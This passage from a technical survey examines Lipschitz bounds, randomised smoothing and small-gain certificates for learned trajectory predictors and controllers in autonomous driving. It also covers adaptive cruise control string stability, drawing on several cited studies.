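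For networks with five hidden layers that recognise handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods. Fazlyab and colleagues also report that the true Lipschitz constants were very close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower limit. That norm is a lower limit on the bounds LipSDP can prove, but the true constant can be smaller. For example, the network $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ returns $x$, so its constant is 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.

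Network size is the main obstacle to using LipSDP for driving. The largest network tested had 50,000 neurons and took about 12 minutes, but only after it was split into five-layer pieces. Multiplying the results for those pieces brings back some of the overestimate. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the simple product, despite several years of improvements.

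Local Lipschitz bounds can be much smaller than global ones because they cover only a limited range of inputs. The function $10\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$ has a global Lipschitz constant of 10, but its constant is zero for inputs below 2. Local bounds suit the deviation bound, which only requires gains that hold around the reference path, but engineers have to recompute them for every new scene. Sampling slopes at random points is quicker, but it can miss the steepest one.

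### Why attention has no global bound

Many recent predictors, including Wayformer, are transformers. Their central component, self-attention, lets each element of a scene, such as a car or a piece of lane, collect information from the others. For elements described by single numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

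so each output is a weighted average of all the elements, and the weights depend on the products $x_i x_j$.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no global Lipschitz constant. At $x_i = 0$ all the weights are equal, and the slope of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $a$ times the variance of the elements, plus $1/n$. Because the variance is unbounded, so is the slope.

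For example, with $a = 1$ and three elements at 0, $r$ and $-r$, the slope at the first element is $(2r^2+1)/3$, which is 1 for $r = 1$, 67 for $r = 10$ and 6,667 for $r = 100$. With $r = 10$, moving the first element from 0 to 0.3 moves its output from 0 to 9.5, because nearly all the weight shifts to the element at 10. If the elements are far apart, a small change in one of them is enough to switch attention from one element to another.

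A predictor only considers road users within some distance, so its inputs are bounded in practice. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is therefore not a significant limitation. Bounded inputs do ensure that a Lipschitz constant exists, but a control engineer also needs the constant to be small. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the number of elements, so the guarantee would be weakest in crowded scenes.

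Kim and colleagues also proposed a replacement, L2 attention, whose weights depend on the distance between elements instead of their product. It has a global Lipschitz constant if the network applies the same weight matrix to both elements when comparing them. In the peak measure, the main factor in their bound rises only from 4.4 with 10 elements to 10.5 with 100, but this factor applies to each attention layer, and a transformer has many.

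### What a small bound costs in accuracy

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how well a transformer can perform with a small Lipschitz bound by limiting the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They also had to change the architecture. A standard transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant even if the block's own constant is 1, so after 20 such blocks the bound would be about a million. They replaced this sum with a weighted average, rescaled the attention and removed layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network and can be very steep when those signals are nearly equal.

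Their largest models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next piece of text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Tightly constrained | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loosely constrained | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The bound of $10^{264}$ is probably very loose, because that network operated far from the worst case on a batch of 393,000 text tokens. The largest value inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard network. However, a certificate can only use the bound that engineers have proved.

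Smaller networks lost less accuracy when their bounds were lowered. One image classifier matched the 45% accuracy of an ordinary network while reducing the bound from 7,619 to 15. A forecast of a car's path may also need to change less abruptly with its input than a text prediction does, so a driving model could lose less accuracy. Even so, a bound of 10 is far above the 0.6 that the gap example needs. Rescaling can't remove the difference, because dividing a forecast in metres by 10 makes it wrong, whereas dividing all of a classifier's scores by 10 doesn't change which one is highest.

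Researchers have gone further with other architectures. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified image classifiers to a billion parameters without using attention, which it describes as lacking straightforward Lipschitz control. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against input changes as large as those certified for convolutional networks.

### When the likeliest forecast changes

A planner that uses only the most likely path switches to a completely different one when a tiny input change shifts the probabilities of two paths from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%. If the car ahead brakes in the new path, the forecast gap error might jump by 3 m, and the planner's correction in the gap example might jump by 1.5 m.

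No limit on the network's weights can prevent this. The network's scores can change as gradually as we like, but choosing the highest score is a discontinuous step, and Brau and colleagues point out that a function with a jump can't have a Lipschitz constant. A bound on the scores does show how far the input can move before the choice changes. If the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$ and the best one leads by $m$, the choice stays the same for any input change smaller than

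$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

When the network converts scores to probabilities with a softmax, the lead is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. With $L = 10$ per metre, a 90/10 split guarantees that the choice stays the same for input changes up to 16 cm, and a 51/49 split guarantees it only up to 3 mm. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the other driver's intentions are unclear.

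The certificate also covers only the stability of the forecast. If the network is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong for all similar inputs. The overconfident forecast in Zoox's Las Vegas crash might have passed such a test easily.

If the planner uses all the forecasts at once, weighting each by its probability, the gain becomes finite. A shift from 51/49 to 49/51 then changes the average gap error by 6 cm instead of 3 m, and the correction by 3 cm. The gain may still be large, however. With $L = 10$, the probabilities can change by up to 3.5 per metre of input, so the average forecast can move by up to 10.6 m per metre.

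Planning for the average forecast can also work badly. If the car ahead either brakes or doesn't, planning for half the braking leaves the ego vehicle too close in one case and needlessly slow in the other. Planners can instead average the cost of each plan over the forecasts, which at least assigns a collision its full cost before averaging. But the best plan may then jump when two very different plans are almost equally good, as described in the last section. A planner that keeps clear of every forecast path regardless of its probability doesn't react when two forecasts switch between 51% and 49%, but it may find no way through a busy junction.

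### Measured sensitivity

In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to a vehicle's observed track that make its forecast less accurate. They tested two predictors, Trajectron++ and Grip++, on 100 scenes from each of two datasets. Changes averaging between 0.12 m and 0.45 m multiplied the average forecast error by 1.9 to 4.2.

These results give lower bounds on the predictor's gain. If the error rises from 1.00 m to 4.23 m, the forecast must have moved by at least 3.23 m on average. Dividing that distance by the change in the track gives a ratio that the gain must reach or exceed in at least one scene. The paper labels the track change a mean squared error but gives it in metres, so the table treats it as an average distance. The last column shows the ratio that correct forecasts can reach for vehicles at constant speed, as in the 13 cm example.

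| Predictor | Dataset | Change to track | Average error before and after | Ratio, at least | Ratio for correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.12 m | 3.84 m, 8.15 m | 36 | 8 |
| Grip++ | nuScenes | 0.21 m | 4.34 m, 8.27 m | 19 | 8 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 0.45 m | 1.99 m, 4.05 m | 4.6 | 8 |
| Grip++ | Apolloscape | 0.29 m | 1.66 m, 4.68 m | 10 | 4 |
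| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 0.36 m | 1.00 m, 4.23 m | 9 | 4 |

So some of this sensitivity is legitimate, and the version of Trajectron++ that uses a map is no more sensitive than a correct forecast might need to be. The other four ratios are two to five times as high. Li and colleagues used only Trajectron++'s most likely forecast, so some of its movement may come from switching between paths.

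All these ratios are lower bounds on the gain, since a better search or a different scene might reveal a larger ratio. A certificate needs an upper bound, which no number of tests can provide. The results also provide little information about $s$, because the changes were to the other vehicle's track.

To keep the altered tracks realistic, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) required that a vehicle could physically drive each one and still complete its original manoeuvre afterwards. Prediction errors and collision rates rose significantly even with these constraints.

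### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any predictor, including a transformer, without analysing its weights. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applies it to pedestrian forecasts. The method makes many copies of the observed track with random noise added, runs the predictor on each, and takes the mean or median of the results as the new forecast.

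The median version has a simple guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the track changes by at most $R$, each coordinate of the median forecast stays between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the original track:

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)} \;\le\; \text{median forecast} \;\le\; q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $R = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Here $R$ measures the whole track at once. Shifting all nine observed positions by 10 cm counts as a change of 30 cm.

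The mean version requires a fixed output range, so Bahari and colleagues clip forecasts to the range of the predictor's outputs on its training data. Their formula implies that if this range has width $w$, the smoothed forecast has an incremental gain of at most about $0.4w/\sigma$ in each coordinate. This bound is finite even if the original predictor jumps, whereas layer products and LipSDP cannot give a finite bound in that case.

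The bound is too large for the small-gain theorem to apply. With a range of 20 m and noise of 10 cm, the gain could be as high as 80. Lowering the bound to 0.6 would take noise of about 13 m, which would hide most of the information in the track. Bahari and colleagues also describe how more noise tightens the guarantee but makes the forecast less accurate. They recover some accuracy by filtering the noisy tracks before the predictor receives them.

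The median version can give tighter ranges when the noisy forecasts are close together. When they split between two paths, the guaranteed range extends from one path to the other, and the median can shift quickly between them.

For predictors that return several paths, Bahari and colleagues certify only the path closest to the one the pedestrian took. A planner can't know in advance which path that will be. *TrajRS* (2026) also defines robustness for all possible predictions, which is closer to what a planner needs.

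Smoothing limits how far the forecast moves when its input changes, but not how far the forecast is from the pedestrian's true path. Conformal prediction aims to cover the true path, but its guarantee depends on the data used to set its error radius. The smoothing bound holds for any change to the input up to size $R$, whatever the cause. In practice, engineers estimate the percentiles from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so the bound holds only with high probability, and each forecast requires many runs of the network.

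### Forecasts built one step at a time

Some models forecast only the next moment, then use that forecast as the input for the one after. This is common in world models, networks that learn how a scene changes so that a planner can try out actions in imagination. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWM*, analyse how errors grow in such a model. If each step adds a new error of at most $M$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $N$, the error after $h$ steps is at most

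$$M\,(1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^{h-1}) + N^h \varepsilon_0,$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error at the start. A one-step factor of $N$ becomes $N^h$.

A six-second forecast in steps of 0.1 seconds takes 60 steps, and each step can multiply an error by up to $N$. If $N = 0.95$, a starting error shrinks to at most 5%, and new errors of 1 cm per step add up to at most 19 cm. If $N = 1.05$, the starting error can grow 19-fold and the new errors can add up to 3.5 m. If $N = 1.1$, the starting error can grow 300-fold. A useful bound for a model that forecasts step by step therefore requires a very accurate value for $N$.

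In Wang and colleagues' analysis, $N$ is the product of the norms of several weight matrices, the steepness of the network's activation functions and the Lipschitz constant of the planner. The planner's constant is included because the planner chooses imagined actions from the imagined scene, so a planner that reacts sharply to changes in the scene can make the model's forecasts worse before the car moves. Like any product of norms, this $N$ may be a large overestimate, so a value above 1 doesn't prove that errors will grow.

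Predictors that output the whole path at once avoid this kind of growth within a forecast. Larger time steps also reduce the number of multiplications, but each factor may be larger because the predictor must look further ahead at each step.

### Where the recordings end

Engineers could fit an error bound to recorded drives instead of deriving it from the network's weights, but the bound may fail at offsets the recordings don't cover. Suppose the human drivers stayed within 50 cm of the lane centre, and the forecast error never grew by more than 20 cm per metre of offset. A value of $s = 0.2$ would fit all the data. It would still fit if the network's error had an extra term $3\,\text{ReLU}(|x| - 0.5)$, where $x$ is the offset in metres, because that term is zero within 50 cm of the centre. At an offset of 1 m, the term would add 1.5 m to the error.

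Statistical guarantees can also fail when the data changes. The bound that Wang and colleagues use for their model's error on new data assumes that this data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so they have to add a separate term for the shift to a new task, and that term grows with every step. In closed loop, the planner's actions determine which situations the predictor has to forecast. An error bound measured with one planner may therefore not hold for another, even on the same roads.

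In their simulations, a driving system based on a world model learned to turn right in moderate traffic and completed 68% of its test runs on that task. Without further training, it completed between 28% and 40% on four new tasks: a roundabout, two left turns, and a right turn in denser traffic in another town. An hour of additional training with AdaWM raised this to between 66% and 82%. The drop on the new tasks doesn't measure forecast error alone, because some of it came from the planner, which had also been trained for the original task.

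A proven Lipschitz constant would close part of this gap. Suppose we replay the traffic from a recorded scene but shift the ego vehicle's track by up to $r$ metres from where the human drove. If the forecast moves by at most $L$ metres per metre of shift, its error is at most the recorded error plus $Lr$, even where no driver has ever been. A 1 m shift adds at most 0.3 m of error if $L = 0.3$, but could add 10 m, more than the width of two traffic lanes, if $L = 10$.

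## Certificates proved for learned components inside a control loop

Engineers can sometimes certify a whole control loop if the learned component's error grows only gradually with distance from its training data. Dean, Matni and colleagues did this in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) for a vehicle that finds its position with a camera and a learned model. To their knowledge, it was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system. Estimating the vehicle's own position is easier than forecasting what other people will do, but both errors enter the loop in much the same way.

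### A vehicle that relies on a learned position estimate

The vehicle's state $x_k$ (position and velocity) follows known linear dynamics,

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + Hw_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the control input and $w_k$ is a disturbance, such as a change in the target position. A learned model turns each camera image $z_k$ into a position estimate $p(z_k) = Cx_k + e_k$, where $C$ picks out the position and $e_k$ is the error. A linear controller acts on these estimates.

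Everything except the error is linear, so the vehicle's path is the path it would take with perfect sensing plus a response $\Phi e$ to the sensing errors. The norm $\lVert\Phi\rVert$ is the peak-to-peak gain from sensing error to state, written $G$ in earlier sections.

Let $x_d$ be a path made up of training points close to the vehicle. The proof uses three other quantities:

- $R_0$ is the largest error at any training point.
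- $S$ is the slope bound. Within a radius $r$ of a training point, the error changes by at most $S$ metres per metre of distance from that point.
- $D$ is the largest distance from $x_d$ if the vehicle had perfect sensing.

With $|\cdot|$ again standing for the peak over the drive, these give

$$|e| \le R_0 + S\,|x - x_d| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |x-x_d| \le D + \lVert\Phi\rVert\,|e|.$$

If $S\lVert\Phi\rVert$ is below 1, substituting each inequality into the other gives

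$$|x-x_d| \le \frac{D + \lVert\Phi\rVert R_0}{1 - S\lVert\Phi\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |e| \le \frac{R_0 + S D}{1 - S\lVert\Phi\rVert}.$$

The paper's preprint gives the error bound with $D$ where it should have $SD$. If $S$ is below 1, the printed bound is too large but still correct. This condition holds for the vehicles in the paper's experiments whenever the theorem applies. A constant position error passes to them in full, so their $\lVert\Phi\rVert$ is at least 1, and the theorem then requires $S$ to be below 1.

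Suppose $\lVert\Phi\rVert = \tfrac{5}{3}$, as in the gap example, with $R_0 = 0.1$ m, $S = 0.3$ and $D = 0.2$ m. The vehicle then stays within 0.73 m of the training data, and the sensing error never exceeds 0.32 m (the printed formula gives 0.60 m). The closed-loop deviation from the path under perfect sensing is at most $\tfrac{5}{3} \times 0.32 = 0.53$ m.

The slope bound holds only within $r$ of the training data, so the deviation bound must be no larger than $r$. Dean and colleagues write this condition as

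$$\lVert\Phi\rVert \le \frac{1 - D/r}{S + R_0/r}.$$

If this holds, the vehicle never leaves the region where the slope bound applies, by the same step-by-step argument as for the small-gain bound.

Dean and colleagues also use this condition to design the controller. They optimise the closed-loop responses directly, which makes the condition a convex constraint that standard software can handle. The controller can't make its responses to sensing errors and to changes in the target both arbitrarily small. A route with widely spaced waypoints, or one far from the training data, increases $D$ and reduces the sensing error that the condition allows.

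### Estimating the slope

Dean and colleagues estimate $S$ by taking many samples around each training point and recording the steepest slope $\hat S$. If no point within $r$ is more than $\varepsilon$ from a sample, they prove that

$$S \le \hat S\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

Here $L$ is a local Lipschitz constant of the error, and $\tau$ is a distance from the training point beyond which the steepest slope is assumed to occur. Engineers must supply both.

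With $\hat S = 0.3$, $\varepsilon = 1$ cm, $\tau = 10$ cm and $L = 1$, the formula gives $S \le 0.43$, which raises the deviation bound in the example from 0.73 m to 1.3 m. If $r$ is 1 m, the guarantee no longer holds, solely because of the sampling margin.

Covering a radius $r$ at a spacing of $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions takes about $(r/\varepsilon)^n$ samples per training point. For a radius of 1 m and a spacing of 1 cm, that is 10,000 samples in two dimensions and 100 million in four.

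Dean and colleagues avoid using a statistical average because it may not hold under a new controller and because the theorem requires the worst case, which is much harder to estimate from samples.

### When the condition is exact

Dean and colleagues describe a class of loops where their small-gain condition is exact, although such conditions are often stricter than necessary. In these loops, a constant sensing error moves the vehicle at least as far as any other error pattern of the same size. Suppose $S = 1/\lVert\Phi\rVert$ and the sensing error is proportional to the vehicle's offset, with the worst possible sign. An offset of 10 cm then causes a sensing error just large enough to maintain that offset, so the vehicle never returns to its target.

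The original gap example isn't in this class, because errors that change sign can move the car further than a constant error. The gentler planner, which corrects a quarter of the gap error per step, is, so its limit of $s < 1$ is exact. At $s = 1$ the predictor could output the desired gap whatever the true gap was, and the car would stay wherever it was.

### Tests with camera images

Dean and colleagues tested their controllers on two kinds of images: 64 × 64 pixel pictures of a blurry white circle on a black background, and 800 × 600 pixel dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. They used three learned position estimates:

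- a linear map for the circle;
- visual odometry for the dashboard views, which matches each image against about 200 reference images with known positions;
- a convolutional neural network for the dashboard views, trained on about 30,000 images.

For all three, the error grew with distance from the training data in the way the slope bound assumes.

In a comparison over 200 runs, the robust controllers kept the vehicle close to the training data, while two standard designs steered it away until the position estimate failed. One standard design minimises average cost under random noise, and the other minimises the worst-case effect of errors up to a fixed size. The second failed despite planning for the worst case because it assumed that the size of the error doesn't depend on where the vehicle goes.

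Visual odometry may violate the slope bound when it matches the wrong image features, but the vehicle still behaved safely under the robust controller.

The simulated vehicle was much simpler than a car. It had four state variables and could accelerate independently in two directions, so its steering was unrealistic even though CARLA supplied realistic images.

### When one bad point is enough

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) shows that a small average error can't guarantee stability. In its example, a system moves along a line, and without control its deviation from the target grows at every step. The sensor is exact within a distance $r$ of the target, except at one point where it reports zero. Beyond $r$ it always reports zero.

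A reference path through the bad point can push the system out to $r$. The sensor then shows no deviation, and the actual deviation grows without limit. The average error within $r is still zero, because a single point has no weight in the average. A car in the gap example wouldn't diverge like this, since an uncorrected gap error stays the same, but the sensor example shows how a predictor with an excellent ADE could fail in closed loop.

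Dean and Recht prove a bound on the error of a learned position estimate that holds at every point in a region. Their model estimates a vehicle's position as a weighted average of the positions recorded for similar training images. During training, a second, noisier sensor supplies those positions, and the vehicle drives to random points spread evenly over the region. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the vehicle stays in the region, its worst-case tracking cost rises by at most $\varepsilon$ times the loop's gain from sensing error to cost.

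The data needed grows very quickly with the number of measured dimensions $p$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the extra cost shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $T$ is the number of training samples. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for $p = 2$ and about 16,000 times as much for $p = 10$. The proof assumes that each position produces a unique image and that small changes in one correspond to small changes in the other.

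### Controllers with a built-in gain limit

Engineers can limit a network's gain through its structure instead of measuring the gain after training. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) uses recurrent networks whose energy gain stays below a chosen limit whatever weights training produces.

Saccani and colleagues' controller uses an exact model of the vehicle to predict its next state, subtracts this from the actual state, and gives the network only the difference. With an exact model, this difference is the outside disturbance, which the controller can't influence. The network therefore isn't part of a feedback loop, and any network with finite gain keeps the system stable if the vehicle is already stable without it. If the model is wrong, some of the difference depends on the controller's own actions, and stability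 again depends on the loop gain. They leave that case to future work.

They also let the vehicle retrain its controller while moving. Switching between two stable controllers can itself cause instability, so they allow a switch only if

$$\gamma_F\,(\gamma_M + 1)\,|x| \le r_i,$$

where $\gamma_F$ is the vehicle's gain, $\gamma_M$ is the new network's gain, $|x|$ is the current tracking error and $r_i$ is a budget for the $i$-th switch. In the energy version, the squares of all the budgets must have a finite sum. With $\gamma_F = 2$, $\gamma_M = 4$ and a budget of 1, the vehicle may switch only when its tracking error is at most 0.1.

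In one simulation, a vehicle followed a circle for 15 seconds while two obstacles moved back and forth. Over 50 runs, the method had a lower average cost than a controller trained in advance and a planner that repeatedly optimised a fixed sequence of moves. In another test, two vehicles passed through a narrow valley, and retraining reduced the cost by 35% compared with the controller trained in advance, or by 40% when the vehicles received sudden pushes.

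The guarantee covers stability but not collisions. The obstacles affect only the cost that the network is meant to minimise, so a bad forecast of their motion could make the vehicle hit one without making it unstable. The gain limit can also prevent an evasive move, because a network with finite gain outputs zero when its input is zero. An undisturbed vehicle exactly on its reference path therefore wouldn't swerve for an obstacle.

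### Tracking a path with a learned vehicle model

Contraction theory studies systems in which any two runs move closer together over time. It gives a simple bound when engineers have learned a model of the vehicle's own dynamics. Suppose a controller makes the distance between any two runs of the model shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per step, and the real vehicle's next position differs from the model's by at most $d + s\rho$ when it is $\rho$ from the planned path. Then

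$$\rho_{k+1} \le \lambda\rho_k + d + s\rho_k,$$

so a vehicle that starts on the path stays within $d/(1-\lambda-s)$ of it, provided that $\lambda + s$ is below 1. This is the small-gain bound with $G = 1/(1-\lambda)$.

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $d = 2$ cm, the vehicle stays within 10 cm of its path if $s = 0$ and within 20 cm if $s = 0.1$. At $s = 0.2$ there is no bound. Engineers have to estimate $d$ and $s$ from samples and prove $\lambda$ for the learned model throughout the region, but they don't need to know the true dynamics. The estimates and the proof get harder as the number of state variables grows. Runs often converge only in a specially chosen measure of distance, and converting the result back to metres makes the bound larger.

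This kind of tracking bound covers only how well the vehicle follows its plan. If a wrong forecast makes the planner move the path by 4 m, the vehicle will follow the new path just as accurately.

### Distance from a trusted reference

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares a system controlled by a neural network with a linear reference model whose behaviour engineers trust. This is close to the question of how far prediction errors make a closed loop deviate, except that the learned component is the controller rather than the predictor.

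They split the difference between the two controllers' outputs into two parts. One is the network's training error along the reference path, and the other is the network's slope times the deviation from that path. These correspond to $R_0$ and $S|x - x_d|$ in Dean and colleagues' proof. Zenati and Aouf then use integral quadratic constraints to find a number $\gamma$ such that

$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2 < \gamma\sqrt{\lVert d\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\hat x\rVert_2^2},$$

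where $y$ and $\hat y$ are the outputs of the real system and the reference model, $d$ is the command signal, $\hat x$ is the reference state, and all sizes use the energy measure.

The reported $\gamma$ is 0.04 for a robot arm with one joint. For a simulated Mars landing with six state variables, it is between 0.10 and 0.20 for position and between 0.01 and 0.02 for velocity. In 100 simulated landings that started more than 8 km away in one direction and about 4 km away in the other, the final errors were at most 170 m in the first direction and 460 m in the second.

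In their plots of these results, Zenati and Aouf draw a band around the reference path as if $\gamma$ limited the deviation at every instant, but the theorem proves only that $\gamma$ limits the energy of the whole deviation. In continuous time, a brief spike can be large and still have little energy. For example, a deviation of 1 radian that lasts a hundredth of a second has an energy measure of 0.1. Their second theorem bounds the peak, but they give no value for that bound in either case study.

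The numbers for the robot arm are also inconsistent. Near its resting position, gravity accelerates the arm back toward that position at 10 rad/s² per radian, while the network, according to its printed slope, accelerates it away at 11.2. A small deviation would then grow by about 60% per second, so the reported $\gamma$ can't follow from these numbers. There may be a misprint, since the simulated arm follows its reference closely.

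A small deviation doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Zenati and Aouf label one of their simulated descents a failed landing, even though the spacecraft stayed inside its predicted band.

### How controller gain changes the effect of errors

A learned component's errors can do much more harm with one controller than with another. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, studies robots in which a network trained to copy an expert outputs target positions. A PD controller then moves each joint toward its target with a force proportional to the distance (the stiffness $K_p$) and resists motion in proportion to speed (the damping $K_d$). For a joint with mass $m$, a position error $q$ and an error $\xi$ in the target, the motion near the expert's path follows

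$$m\,\ddot q = -K_p\,q - K_d\,\dot q + K_p\,\xi.$$

If the target errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the position error settles at a value proportional to $K_p/K_d$. Controllers with low stiffness ($K_p$) and high damping ($K_d$) therefore suppress random errors best.

Seo tested this in two simulations. In the first, every setting received random target errors of the same size, and a run failed if the position error reached 0.3 within one second. In the second, which used somewhat different stiffness and damping values, trained networks controlled a robot arm that picked up a can.

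| Controller setting | Failures with random errors | Trained network's error on held-out recordings | Failures with trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, strong damping | 1% | 0.68 | 0% |
| Stiff, strong damping | 26% | 0.38 | 1% |
| Soft, weak damping | 22% | 0.71 | 21% |
| Stiff, weak damping | 75% | 0.27 | 89% |

The network with the lowest error on recordings failed most often. Ranking predictors by ADE could mislead in the same way. (The controller setting also changes the targets that the network has to learn, so the recorded errors aren't fully comparable.)

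A worst-case bound would not show these differences. In the test with random errors, even the settings with weaker damping had enough to prevent overshoot, so the peak-to-peak gain is exactly 1 in all four cases, although the failure rates range from 1% to 75%.

The variance formula doesn't cover systematic errors. A target that is always 10 cm off moves the joint by 10 cm at any stiffness. Forecast errors like the one that led two Waymo robotaxis to hit the same truck are systematic, so a softer controller wouldn't remove them.

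Seo also proves an upper bound on the probability of failure. In the test with random errors, the bound exceeds 100% for all four settings, so it is useful only for ranking them.

### What each result takes as known

All of these guarantees rely on a good model of most of the loop, and none of the systems analysed has more than eight state variables:

| Work | Known exactly | Estimated or assumed | State variables | What the result limits |
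|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Linear vehicle dynamics | $S$ and $R_0$ from samples; smoothness of the error assumed | 4 | Distance from training data |
| Dean and Recht | Linear vehicle dynamics | Position model from samples; smoothness of the images assumed | 4 | Extra tracking cost |
| Saccani and colleagues | Vehicle dynamics, limit on network gain | Sampled disturbances, used for tuning but not for the stability proof | 4 and 8 | Energy of the tracking error |
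| Zenati and Aouf | Linear part of the dynamics, network weights | Limits on the nonlinear parts over an operating range | 2 and 6 | Energy of the deviation from the reference |
| Seo | Linearised dynamics, controller settings | Size of the network's errors; independence assumed | 2 | Probability of a large position error |

### What a forecaster would need

Dean and colleagues assume in their proof that the sensing error is a function of the vehicle's state. If the vehicle returns to the same place at the same speed, the camera produces the same image and the model makes the same error. Forecasts of other people can have different errors in identical scenes, because those scenes can have different futures.

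For example, a car waiting in a driveway may pull out in one scene and stay put in another that looks identical at the start. If its positions in the two scenes are 18 m apart after six seconds, as in the first section, any single forecast must be at least 9 m off in one of them. $R_0$ is therefore at least 9 m however good the predictor is, and with a gain of $\tfrac{5}{3}$ the deviation bound is at least 15 m. The slope between the two scenes is infinite, since the error changes while the state doesn't.

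Adding the driver's intention to the state would make the error a function of the state again, but no sensor measures intention, and the driver may not have decided what to do yet. Forecasts also take longer to check. A second sensor can check a position estimate immediately, but a car that plans ten times a second will plan 60 more times before it can fully check a six-second forecast.

A forecaster's state would also have far too many dimensions to sample densely. Ten road users, each with two position and two velocity coordinates, make 40 dimensions. If Dean and Recht's rate applied to all 40, halving the bound would take about 18 trillion times as much data.

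The approach of Dean and colleagues carries over to a single recorded scene with replayed traffic, where the forecast error depends only on time and the ego vehicle's track. If the planner and vehicle respond linearly, the same algebra bounds the deviation in that scene. Here $R_0$ is the largest forecast error along the recorded drive, $S$ is the predictor's slope bound, and $D$ is how far the ego vehicle would be from the recorded drive with perfect forecasts. On a real road, the algebra would also have to account for other traffic reacting to the ego vehicle.

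## When other road users react to the plan

Other road users respond to the ego vehicle's motion, and this reaction feedback forms a second loop around the predictor, planner and vehicle. The reaction gain, $\beta$, is how far other people's paths change per unit of change in the ego vehicle's plan. Engineers can retune the planner or retrain the predictor, but they can't set $\beta$ because it depends on how drivers and pedestrians behave.

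### How a slowdown grows from car to car

The simplest reaction to measure is how one car follows another. A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from car to car. This requires the gain from each car's speed to its follower's speed to be at most one.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested adaptive cruise control (ACC), which automatically keeps a gap to the car ahead. Without its delay, their model of the following car is

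$$\dot v = k_1\,(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v),$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v$ is the follower's speed, $\eta$ is the gap at standstill and $t_h$ is the time gap. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the follower responds to a wrong gap and to a speed difference. At frequency $\omega$, the gain $\Gamma$ from one car's speed to the next satisfies

$$|\Gamma|^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2 + (k_1t_h+k_2)^2\omega^2}.$$

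This is at most one at every frequency if

$$k_1t_h^2 + 2k_2t_h \ge 2,$$

which is the general criterion from Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, applied to this model. Longer time gaps and stronger responses both help.

Gunter and colleagues fitted the model, including a delay, to seven car models from two manufacturers, using data from over 1,200 miles of driving. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. The fitted constants put the left-hand side of the criterion between 0.30 and 0.89, so the cars would amplify disturbances even with no delay. For example, a full-size sedan keeps a time gap of 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting, but with the same $k_1$ and $k_2$ and no delay, it would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable. The fitted delay of 0.95 seconds raises the sedan's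 peak gain from 1.13 to 1.28.

Seven of these sedans then followed a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switches off. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph for the lead car to 25 mph for the last, or about 23% per car. (Korbmacher and colleagues write in their review that it grew to 19 mph, but 19 mph is the increase.) The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph.

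Later tests mostly found the same instability. Korbmacher and colleagues report that five ACC cars at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond and amplified disturbances, and that a test of ten cars at ZalaZONE in Hungary confirmed the instability. However, several other experiments suggest that long gap settings can make ACC string stable.

The evidence on whether human drivers amplify disturbances is mixed. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) estimated the energy gain for each pair of cars at AstaZero, and 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving were below one. But in a 2008 experiment, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Both results could be right. If each driver amplifies a wave by 5%, it grows by only 22% over four followers, which is easy to miss, but 25-fold over three laps of a 22-car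 ring.

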